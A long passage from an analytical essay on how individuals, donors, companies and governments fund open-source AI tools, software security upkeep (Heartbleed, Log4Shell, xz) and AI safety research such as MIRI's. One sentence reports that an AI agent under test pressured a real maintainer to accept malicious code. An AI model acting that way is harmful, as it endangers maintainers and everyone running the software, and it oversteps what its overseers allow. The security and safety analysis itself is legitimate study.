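Land's program relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried each puzzle in several ways and chose between the answers. He did not train a model himself. OpenAI had reported a score of no more than about 54% for GPT-5.2 on its own, so Land's procedure added nearly 19 percentage points. The program cost about $39 a puzzle to run, so one pass through the 120 test puzzles cost less than $5,000. Many individuals could afford that, though earlier attempts would have added to the total.

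By the b × T formula, a nine-day head start is worth almost nothing. Land may have contributed more by showing how much a good procedure could improve an existing model's results, but Google's system was probably almost finished by then. He was also competing directly with companies that can build a similar procedure into their next model. Gerganov had less competition from them, because most leading AI companies make their money running large models on their own computers and had little reason to help people run small ones at home.

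### Donated chips

EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met in an online chat room in July 2020, went further and trained language models. OpenAI had recently described GPT-3 without releasing its weights, and the volunteers wanted a model that anyone could study. They first assembled the Pile, a free collection of more than 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. Google then lent them chips to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters released in June 2021. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022.

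Training GPT-J on about 400 billion tokens took about 1.4 × 10²² operations. Renting that much computing power now would cost roughly $17,000 to $81,000. It would have cost more in 2021, but a few private donors could probably have paid for it if no company had lent the chips. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest language model of its kind that anyone could download until Meta released larger ones about three months later.

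EleutherAI's data and research tools stayed influential for longer. Meta trained LLaMA, the first model that llama.cpp ran, partly on Books3, a section of the Pile, the dataset these volunteers assembled. Books3 held nearly 200,000 books, many of them copied without permission, and authors have sued several AI companies over it. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of 16 models trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 saved stages of each, so that researchers could follow how a model learns. Few companies had a commercial reason to publish such a set, so Pythia may be the project where the group made the most difference.

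The group became a non-profit institute in early 2023, with donations from Friedman, who also backed Gerganov, and from companies such as Stability AI and Hugging Face. By the definition used here, companies had partly absorbed it, although none owned it.

### DeepSeek and one man's hedge fund

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a borderline case. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that trades shares by computer. High-Flyer had already spent about a billion yuan (roughly $140 million) on a computing cluster with some 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Liang said in 2024 that American restrictions on chip exports were the problem and that money never had been.

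DeepSeek was a corporate programme from the start, because an established company paid for it from its profits. It resembled an individually funded project in that one person, Liang, could decide to spend the money without convincing outside investors. He could therefore publish weights and methods that a venture capitalist might have wanted to keep secret.

DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, and many people repeated this as the cost of catching up with American companies. But if DeepSeek spent the same share of its research computing on final runs as Z.ai and MiniMax did, its research computing cost about $24–46 million in total, before salaries. DeepSeek's R1 model, built on V3, made reasoning models available to anyone in January 2025, but Alibaba released competing open models about three months later. Few donors could pay for such a programme, so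 DeepSeek is better evidence for giving one person control of a large budget than for small budgets.

### AI coding tools and one person's reach

Steinberger's one-hour prototype suggests that AI coding tools could let one programmer do the work of many. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), in which He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that somebody else reviews) they completed. Output per person approached double only in the tenth month.

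To isolate the effect of AI tools, the study compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with experience. With the strictest controls for changes over time, the gain was about 50%. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain, and developers did not have to undo changes more often than before.

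Small projects might do better, because the gain was concentrated in newer code, with little in old code, and a new project has only new code. But the company paid for unlimited use of the tools, while an individual founder would have to limit spending. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

A lone programmer also has nobody to share the work of reviewing code. Each reviewer at the company soon handled about twice as many pull requests, software reviewed more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. In June 2026, Gerganov wrote that he would use a local model for coding much more if he didn't have to spend so much time reviewing other people's contributions.

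The gains look smaller still in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of recorded changes by 40%, agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases rose much less, by 30% according to MIT Sloan's summary of the research and by 20% according to LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026). Across four app stores, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

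They explain the gap by human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally, the standard formula for output with that elasticity is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's contribution, H is the human contribution, and both start at 1. Raising A to 2.8 while H stays at 1 increases output by 24%. Even unlimited AI would increase it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made here for illustration, but they show how a huge increase in code can lead to a small increase in releases.

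A person working alone has this problem because H cannot grow much. AI tools can help a founder reach a first version sooner, but someone still has to decide what to build, check that it is safe and answer users. If more apps compete for the same total use, the average new app finds fewer users. Averages are a poor guide to exceptional projects, though, and the few that become important may gain far more than 30%.

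AI coding tools may especially help small projects by letting one person work in unfamiliar fields. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which accompanies a study of 160,000 developers, estimates that AI raised the developers' quarterly contributions by only 3.6%, but suggests that programmers who use it may move more readily into new kinds of software. A large company can ask a specialist for help with encryption or graphics, but a lone founder has to learn these subjects or leave them out. Small teams at large companies also benefit from these tools.

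### Does absorption spread influence or transfer control?

The developers of these projects joined companies sooner than Torvalds did. He took a job at a technology company about six years after announcing Linux, while Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face after less than three years and Steinberger joined OpenAI after less than three months. Two cases don't establish a trend, but AI companies have plenty of money and already supply the models these projects depend on.

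On one view, joining a large company carries a founder's work to people he could never have reached otherwise. The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected Steinberger's work to become a core part of the company's products. The program has also spread. According to OpenClaw's announcement of its foundation, Microsoft built an agent for businesses on OpenClaw's code, Tencent added full-time maintainers for security and stability, and Red Hat employs a core maintainer. The new non-profit foundation lists a full-time staff of ten. If each costs $150,000 a year, which is a guess, together they cost $1.5 million a year, at least six times what Steinberger had been losing. Few founders could pay that for long, even after selling a company.

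A single owner can also solve problems that separate volunteers cannot. Gerganov complained in March 2026 that people running models at home often got poor results because the task passed through a long chain of fragile components written by different groups. Hugging Face maintains Transformers, the library that most model developers use, and plans to make it work with llama.cpp with a single click. Willison was optimistic about the move because he thought Hugging Face had looked after Transformers well.

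Others fear that companies will control the projects they absorb. Open licences limit this risk, because anyone can copy the published code of llama.cpp or OpenClaw and continue developing it separately. But a licence doesn't give others the original developers' future work or their knowledge of the code. If an owner told its staff to work mainly on features for its own chips, a rival could start a separate version but might struggle to find enough people able to review the changes.

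A founder who hands a project to a company also can't choose that company's next owner. Gerganov chose Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 and had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* reports that Delangue approached Nvidia in the summer of 2026, saying Hugging Face needed more resources, scale and visibility. Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to every chip maker. It made a similar promise about the open-source software of SchedMD, which it bought in December 2025. The Justice Department has examined that purchase too.

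So far there is better evidence that being absorbed by a company spreads a project's influence than that it harms the project. OpenClaw has gained paid staff and security work, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI or Hugging Face has blocked a feature to hurt a rival. But both moves happened only in February 2026, and a company has little reason to interfere while its interests match the project's. Nvidia would have a reason to interfere with llama.cpp if it completes the purchase and improvements for other companies' chips start to reduce its sales.

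The number of companies that fund a project probably matters more than whether any company does. Linux has contributors from more than 200 known employers, so none of them can easily impose its own plans. OpenClaw's foundation has several donors, of which the University of Michigan is the largest, and works with more than 30 organisations, but Steinberger still makes the main decisions and OpenAI pays his salary. Llama.cpp has many outside contributors, but a single company employs its core team. A donor who wanted to keep llama.cpp independent could pay one or two reviewers who work for nobody else. This would cost far more than Gerganov's first evening of work on it, but very little compared with training a frontier model.

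## The security record of software kept up by volunteers

A donor can pay reviewers for one project, but thousands of shared programs need the same review for as long as anyone uses them. Upkeep also gets little credit, because people notice new features but not the break-ins that upkeep prevents.

Everyone who uses free software benefits when a fault is fixed, including those who paid nothing. Suppose a fault would cost 10,000 firms $20,000 each, and a $200,000 review would lower the chance of this by ten percentage points. The review would save the firms an expected $20 million in total but only $2,000 each, so no firm would pay for it alone.

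Companies spend billions of dollars a year on open source, but their employees mostly work on what the company needs. Volunteers, too, choose what they work on. Ralph Goers, who wrote the first version of Log4j 2, says in *Become a sponsor to Ralph Goers* that he has a full-time job and usually spends his spare time on the issues that interest him most. Log4j 2 had a serious security flaw that nobody noticed for eight years.

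### Measuring neglect

Champion and Hill (2021), in *Underproduction*, call a program underproduced when its quality is low for its importance. They looked for such programs in Debian, the collection of free software described earlier, and ranked its 21,902 packages in two ways. For importance, they counted how many of about 200,000 computers had each package installed. For quality, they estimated how quickly people dealt with its bugs, allowing for how serious the bugs were. Rank 1 went to the package with the fewest installations or the slowest repairs. The underproduction factor is

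U = ln(importance rank / quality rank)

A package with an importance rank of 20,000 and a quality rank of 2,000 scores ln(10), or about 2.3. One with equal ranks scores zero, and a negative score means a package gets better care than its popularity would suggest.

At least 4,327 packages, about a fifth of the total, were clearly underproduced. As a check, Champion and Hill counted how often someone other than the official maintainer updated a package. Their model predicts about 0.5 such updates for a package that scores 5 and 0.05 for one that scores zero. But popular packages with slow repairs would attract outside help anyway, so the check is not fully independent.

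The 4,327 underproduced packages are also not necessarily dangerous. Ranks are relative, so some packages would look underproduced even if volunteers maintained all of them well. Of the 30 worst, 12 belonged to desktop systems, and the worst was a tool for managing a computer's power settings. Slow repairs to such software may inconvenience many people without giving attackers a way in.

A follow-up study, *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (Champion and Hill, 2024), found that a package's odds of underproduction were about 20% higher for each additional person who had uploaded versions of it, and about 41% higher for each additional year of age. People may join because a package is already in trouble, so the first result doesn't show that extra helpers do harm. Champion and Hill think the best case is one dedicated person who doesn't look after many other packages. That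 is encouraging for small projects, as long as the person stays.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic between websites and browsers. In April 2014 researchers disclosed a fault in it that they named Heartbleed. To check that a connection still worked, one computer could send another a short message along with its length, and the other would send the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to it in the other computer's memory, sometimes including passwords or the site's secret keys.

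Walden's *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that 24–55% of popular encrypted websites had the Heartbleed fault in OpenSSL. The project had no full-time developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Walden counts two main developers, while Champion and Hill count four, all volunteers. Estimates put the cost of repairing the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas ten full-time developers at $200,000 a year each would have cost $40 million over twenty years.

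More funding might not have kept the Heartbleed bug out of OpenSSL. A doctoral student wrote the faulty code and a core developer reviewed it, but paid programmers make the same kind of mistake. Anyone could have read the code in the two years before the bug was disclosed, including security staff at the large companies that relied on it. Still, more funding would probably have led someone to find the bug sooner, judging by what happened after OpenSSL received it.

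After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund financed by technology companies. It paid two full-time OpenSSL developers and commissioned a security audit, and other donations funded two more developers. The table gives Walden's figures for vulnerabilities (faults an attacker could use) reported in OpenSSL.

| | Before Heartbleed | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
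|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported per year | 4 | 30 | 7 |
| Average severity, out of 10 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

The jump in OpenSSL vulnerabilities found after Heartbleed was good news, because nearly all of them were old faults. Of the 91 that developers fixed in the following three years, only five were in code written after Heartbleed. OpenSSL had looked safe before because few people were searching for faults. The developers also simplified the code, started requiring a second person to approve every change, and increased the number of automated tests from 42 to 152.

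Heartbleed brought publicity and money at the same time, so Walden can't fully separate their effects. More than 500 new people contributed afterwards, and the publicity alone may have attracted many of them. But about 60% of them made only one change each, so they can't have done much of the routine work.

### Log4Shell

Log4j records events in other programs, such as failed logins. In July 2013 its volunteers accepted a feature, written by someone outside the team, that let Log4j look up extra information while recording an event. The feature also created a fault, later named Log4Shell. If an attacker got a program to record a certain kind of text, sometimes just by typing it into a login form, Log4j would fetch code from an address in the text and run it.

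An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the fault privately on 24 November 2021. News of it spread on 9 December, and the mostly volunteer team released a fix the next day. The team had written the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do, and someone may have worked out the fault from an early version of it. GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet* quotes one member as saying that some of the team stopped sleeping.

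Thousands of other programs contained Log4j, often without their users' knowledge. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official American inquiry, reports that one US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response. At a guessed rate of $60 an hour, that work cost about $2 million. The board also found that attackers had used the fault less than many experts expected, and at the time it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure.

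Log4j had very little funding before the critical bug was exploited. iTnews' *Log4j's project sponsorship skyrockets after critical bug exploitation* reports three sponsors beforehand and 58 for Goers shortly afterwards, most of them individuals. If each of the 58 gave $10 a month, he would receive about $7,000 a year. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, could not easily cover the shortfall. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, puts Apache's income at $2.4 million, compared with $292 million for the Linux Foundation.

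The case that money could have prevented the fault is stronger for Log4j than for Heartbleed. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a reviewer who understood the risks of the new feature could have spotted the problem in 2013, and that the volunteers could not afford one. Sicker likewise suggests in *Become a sponsor to Matt Sicker* that sponsored audits might have found it much sooner, though he was asking for sponsorship himself. A general budget might not have been enough, because somebody would still have had to choose this feature for review. Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security tests would have missed the fault.

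### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were accidents, but in 2024 somebody tried to sabotage xz, a set of file-compression tools that many Linux systems include. One unpaid person had maintained it for years. A newcomer contributed useful work over a long period, gained his trust and became a maintainer too, then hid code in a new version that would have let an attacker into other people's computers. A Microsoft engineer investigated why some logins had become slightly slow and found the hidden code before most users had installed it.

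The attack therefore did little known damage, but it could have been worse than Heartbleed. A second, paid maintainer would have made the attack harder, because a tired volunteer has good reason to welcome help from a stranger. But a patient attacker could also apply for a paid job, so money would have helped mainly by paying for independent checks of each release.

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an AI agent under test had pressed a real maintainer to accept malicious code, and that the maintainer had refused.

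### Companies' software fails too

Software from companies with paying customers and professional staff has failed as badly. In 2020 attackers hid code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, and thousands of organisations, including American government departments, installed it. The next year attackers used faults in Microsoft Exchange, an email system, to break into organisations around the world.

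These cases don't show which kind of software fails more often. In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011), Guido Schryen compared published vulnerabilities and repairs in 17 widely used open and closed programs. He found no sign that being open or closed determined how secure a program was. How quickly developers issued repairs seemed to depend more on the policy of their company or community. The study is old, covers only published vulnerabilities, and includes well-funded open programs such as the Firefox browser. It gives some reason to doubt that open code is inherently unsafe, but doesn't test whether volunteers maintain it as well as paid staff.

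### Public and industry funds

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, later took over from the fund set up after Heartbleed. Its Alpha-Omega project began in 2022 with money from Microsoft and Google. The project helps the most critical software projects directly and uses automated tools to look for faults in many more.

Germany created the Sovereign Tech Fund, now the Sovereign Tech Agency, partly in response to Log4Shell. Shiah, in *Securing the Fundamentals*, describes a €596,160 contract for three Log4j maintainers from September 2023 to the end of 2024, or about €12,400 a month each. Two of them left full-time jobs to do the work. Before the contract, the team had relied mostly on unpaid volunteers, according to Apache Log4j's *Receiving Support from the Sovereign Tech Fund* (2023).

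Within a few months the maintainers had begun to update old code and automate new releases. They had also started publishing lists of Log4j's components and known vulnerabilities, which should help users find out whether a fault affects them. But the funder itself reported these early results, and they don't show whether the team would now catch a fault like the one it accepted in 2013.

In *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024), Ruohonen, Choudhary and Alami compared 44 of the German agency's grants with 24 from the OpenSSF. The average grant appears to have been just under €400,000. (They print "four thousand", but also say that it would pay about six engineers for a year.) The largest group of grants, 25 of the 68, went to the systems that distribute software packages, where one break-in can affect a huge number of programs. The OpenSSF paid for more audits,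 while the German agency funded more work on encryption and network software.

Some funding choices are harder to defend. The German agency granted €450,000 to improve the documentation of one JavaScript library, which Ruohonen and colleagues doubt is critical. They also see a possible conflict of interest in the OpenSSF's support for Linux, because the OpenSSF and Linux both have ties to the Linux Foundation.

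Neither funder has shown how much its grants improved security. The OpenSSF called its own evaluation "largely anecdotal", and Ruohonen and colleagues found no public sign that the German agency assesses projects after their funding ends. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024) cites research on the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of two programming languages. Funded projects tended to have better security practices, and those with more sources of funding did better still. But well-run projects may find it easier to raise money, so OpenSSL's record before and after Heartbleed is better evidence.

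### When finding faults became cheap

Until recently, an important reason to pay for security work was that finding faults took skilled people a long time. AI models have changed this, though at first they mainly produced convincing nonsense. The volunteer-led project curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, used to pay outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, recalls reports that described nonexistent functions and crashes that never happened. He ended the payments at the start of February 2026.

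The reports then got much better. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* dates the change to spring 2026, when Anthropic gave selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI began similar programmes. By May, Torvalds was calling the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", because many people using the same AI tools were reporting the same faults.

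Reports and enquiries to OpenSSL rose from about nine a month in 2025 to as many as 70, according to the project's own account in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of just over 400 reports in a year, 43 led to a published vulnerability. Somebody still had to read the rest, and proving that a fault is harmless can take longer than confirming that it is dangerous. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days of work. At one day each, 70 reports a month would occupy more than three people full-time.

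The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives Anthropic's figures from about June 2026. Anthropic's model had scanned more than 1,000 projects and produced 23,019 findings. The company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, and developers had repaired 97 of these vulnerabilities, or about 6%. Many of the reports were probably recent, so the share repaired should eventually be higher. Still, the model was finding possible faults much faster than people could check and repair them.

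Paying people to find more faults can therefore make things worse. Osborne and colleagues had already warned that such rewards could overwhelm projects with too few maintainers. Google stopped accepting reports to its own open-source reward programme on 1 October 2026, and TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* says the company will reconsider in early 2027. In a Linux Foundation survey reported in Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main concern.

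Companies can take over some of the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, or about 16 per project. This moves much of the work to firms that can afford it. AI can also help maintainers directly, and curl now uses it to review code. But maintainers still have to decide whether to accept a repair, because they know how the rest of the program works.

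Governments and companies have promised more help. In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect vulnerability reports and speed up repairs. Infosecurity Magazine counts at least five industry initiatives announced within about two months, including one from IBM and Red Hat and another from the Linux Foundation. AI companies have mainly contributed their models and reports of the software faults those models detect. These contributions are valuable, but a small project may have more use for a year's salary for a maintainer.

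### Spare time and salaries

Individuals were good at work they could do when they chose and at short, urgent tasks. They wrote programs that half the internet came to use, and Log4j's volunteers had a fix ready 16 days after the first report of the flaw. Paying them in advance might not have produced that fix much sooner.

Volunteers did worse at work that has to be done every week, even when no one wants to do it, such as rereading old code, testing each release and answering reports. OpenSSL improved at this once it had full-time staff. Specialist reviews also need money, though a single grant can pay for one.

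Most of the German agency's grants last two years, which suits a rewrite or an audit better than upkeep. A maintainer who leaves a job for such a contract has to find other work when it ends, even though the reports will keep coming. If each report takes the estimated one day to check and salaries are $200,000, OpenSSL would need about $670,000 a year to check 70 reports a month. A few rich donors could afford that for one project, but they would have to pay it every year.

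Individual donors could not pay to maintain every neglected program. Giving each of the 4,327 underproduced Debian packages a part-time maintainer at $50,000 a year would cost about $216 million annually. Many of those packages don't need one, and even the full sum is under 3% of the $7.7 billion that organisations may already spend on open source each year, so companies and governments could pay for most of this upkeep. Individual donors would probably add more by supporting the few important programs that those funders have overlooked.

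## AI safety research paid for by individuals and foundations

Private donors funded AI safety research long before governments or AI companies took much interest in it. The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, has the longest record. That record is also unusually well documented, because both the institute and a prospective funder have published harsh assessments of its work.

### From hastening AI to making it safe

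Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, which was also the aim of *The Plan to Singularity*. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem now called alignment, which is how to give an AI system goals that are good for people and make sure it keeps them.

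In its 2010 paper on long-term risks, MIRI argued that people should worry about an AI's indifference more than its malice. A very capable AI could pursue almost any goal better with more energy and materials, and people need those to live. The institute wanted to promote "Friendly AI", whose good intentions would survive even if it rewrote its own code. It gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he didn't want people killed. An AI that can foresee the effect of a change to itself should usually protect its goals in the same way. The harder task was to pick the right goals, since human values are complicated and people can't just list them.

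Until 2012 the institute mostly tried to build a community of people interested in such risks. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, and in 2017 it began a programme that involved much more engineering.

Some of the institute's influence may have worked against its aims. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic. But if he was even partly right, the institute helped speed up the technology it was warning about, and that part of its counterfactual impact is negative by its own standards.

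### A funder's case against giving

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute to donors. He had three main objections to its ideas.

He thought a "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

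Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool like Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who can ignore it, whereas an agent would also drive the car. He saw no reason why a very intelligent program could not be limited to showing its results, and thought such a tool might help so much with safety that earlier theories of Friendliness would no longer matter.

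His remaining objection was that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant, and he compared some of its work to designing Facebook before the internet.

Karnofsky had doubts about the organisation as well. It had few impressive endorsements, seldom set goals that an outsider could check, and in 2009 had lost $118,803 to theft, or 22% of that year's budget. He rejected the argument that such an important cause deserves money even if the chance of success is tiny, and noted that the institute's leading figures rejected it too. He suggested that donors who cared about the cause put their money in a fund for later, since withholding it would give the institute a reason to improve.

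Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, largely accepted the complaints about past competence. In the comments on his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, the institute's leaders said they had reported the theft knowing that donors would punish them. They were hiring a bookkeeper but could not yet afford an audit. Small organisations often have this problem, because donors want to see financial controls before they give the money needed to pay for them.

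Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that a safe tool would take much the same expertise to build as a safe agent, because both need an accurate model of the world and of what the user wants. He also argued that having a person review the tool's answer is less safe than it sounds. If a program recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, nobody can confirm by looking at it that the protein will fold as predicted. If programmers make the program favour plans that people find understandable or pleasing, it may select explanations for their effect on the user, whether or not they are true. He added that most software already acts without a person's approval, as when a car adjusts its own stability control, and that few AI experts had thought of tools as the obvious solution.

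Fourteen years later, each man looks partly right. The first widely used language models mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky's tools would have, but companies and hobbyists soon turned them into agents such as OpenClaw because agents are more useful. Neither man's description fits language models very well, though, because developers train behaviour into them without writing out a goal for the whole system. This has made the institute's early theory of goals hard to apply to them, which supports Karnofsky's prediction that the theory would probably prove irrelevant.

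Karnofsky nevertheless changed his mind about the cause. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that he had assumed AI experts had good reasons for ignoring the risk, but concluded after getting to know them better that no academic field had the relevant expertise. The history of philanthropy had also persuaded him that donors sometimes achieve a great deal through careful reasoning, without the quick feedback he used to demand. The post doesn't withdraw his criticisms of MIRI. By then he was at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, and it gave the institute about $7.7 million in 2020.

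### "Largely failed"

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Five months later the institute received its largest donation yet. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. The institute could spend at most $2.5 million of it in each of the next four years, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million.

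Yudkowsky had said in 2011 that researchers on hard problems needed funding that didn't require them to show progress every two years. MIRI now had such funding, and used it to look for a better plan. A government department would have found it hard to keep funding an institute that had just announced that its main programme had failed. But this freedom also removes the pressure that Karnofsky thought charities needed, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a donor is being patient or uncritical.

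In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but after the release of ChatGPT the public and politicians had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. MIRI had concluded after 23 years that its goal required powers only states have. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least to build the legal and technical means to do so.

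Some people close to the institute disagreed. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, wrote in the same update that research was its greater strength, and that regulators needed technical work on how to measure whether a system is safe. One commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem could not be solved. If that is right, the donors paid for too few different ideas, as in the earlier example of a thousand projects sharing one theory.

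Donors continued to fund MIRI after it changed strategy. At the end of 2024, MIRI estimated that its reserves would last two years. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI (2025) set out to raise $6 million to expand its public work. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 people gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added $1.6 million. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Moskovitz gave 61% of the $16.3 million total, and the group of about 350 people gave 11%. By late 2026, MIRI was publishing memos for policymakers, including one on China's willingness to negotiate about AI, and running a news channel on the subject.

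### How much money and how many people

The field was tiny until recently. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. The largest new sum was $10 million Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, to pass on to researchers.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that AI safety now has the equivalent of 600 full-time workers in technical roles and 500 in policy and other non-technical roles, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The total grew by about 40% a year.

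Totals for philanthropic spending are less reliable. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated list of funders, warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that it counts some money twice because funders give to one another. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It gave away around $1 billion in 2025, but most of that went to other causes, and the *Bulletin* can count only the AI grants that Coefficient Giving made public.

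Staff numbers offer a rough check. If each of the 1,100 people costs between $150,000 and $250,000 a year, which is a guess, the field costs $165–275 million a year before any large bills for computing. Companies and governments employ some of them, so donors pay for only part of this. Published grants are consistent with a total of that size:

- SFF recommended about $34 million in grants to 89 organisations in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% went to AI, or about $29 million.
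- Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through a single call for proposals in early 2025.
- FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, received commitments of more than $30 million that year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

These sums overlap, because SFF and Coefficient Giving are both among FAR.AI's main supporters, and some of the commitments probably cover several years.

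State institutes are large compared with any one charity. The UK AI Security Institute's budget was about £66 million (nearly $90 million) in 2025, probably a third to a half of what the whole field spends on staff. Its American counterpart started with much less, receiving up to $10 million from Congress for 2024.

AI companies seldom reveal what they spend on safety. The computing bills quoted earlier cover all research and development. Companies can also reasonably disagree about what counts as safety, since making a model follow instructions also makes it easier to sell. Their promises are hard to check too. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team broke up within a year, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received that share.

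Corporate spending on AI is still far larger. Anthropic spent more than $100 million a day on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so two or three days of that spending would pay every safety researcher in the world for a year.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

A handful of people supply most of the philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving mainly distributes the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Most of SFF's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his wife, Wendy, fund Schmidt Sciences, which also supports FAR.AI. In 2021, Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that it sold for hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than most safety groups ever receive.

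Some organisations would struggle to survive without one of these donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and at least $34.6 million since March 2025. Journalists and governments rely on Epoch's estimates of AI's costs and capabilities, so Coefficient Giving's decisions affect what they know about the industry.

The concentration of funding among a few donors weakens one of the best arguments for private funding, that many separate donors will try more varied ideas than one committee. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tries to address this by having several panels of experts choose its grants. Even so, a researcher with an unfashionable idea may have only three or four funders to apply to, and their staff often know one another.

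Several of the main donors also have a financial interest in AI. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz and Schmidt took part. All three foundations mentioned above therefore have links to early investors in a company that safety researchers need to scrutinise. There is no good evidence that these links have changed a grant, but a researcher who wanted to argue for a law that would cost Anthropic billions might reasonably wonder whether these foundations would fund the work.

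Coefficient Giving has begun to invest in companies as well as make grants. According to Manifund, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial stake in the AI policies it supports. Coefficient Giving forecasts that the shares it donates by the end of 2027 could total several hundred million dollars, but nobody knows what they will actually be worth.

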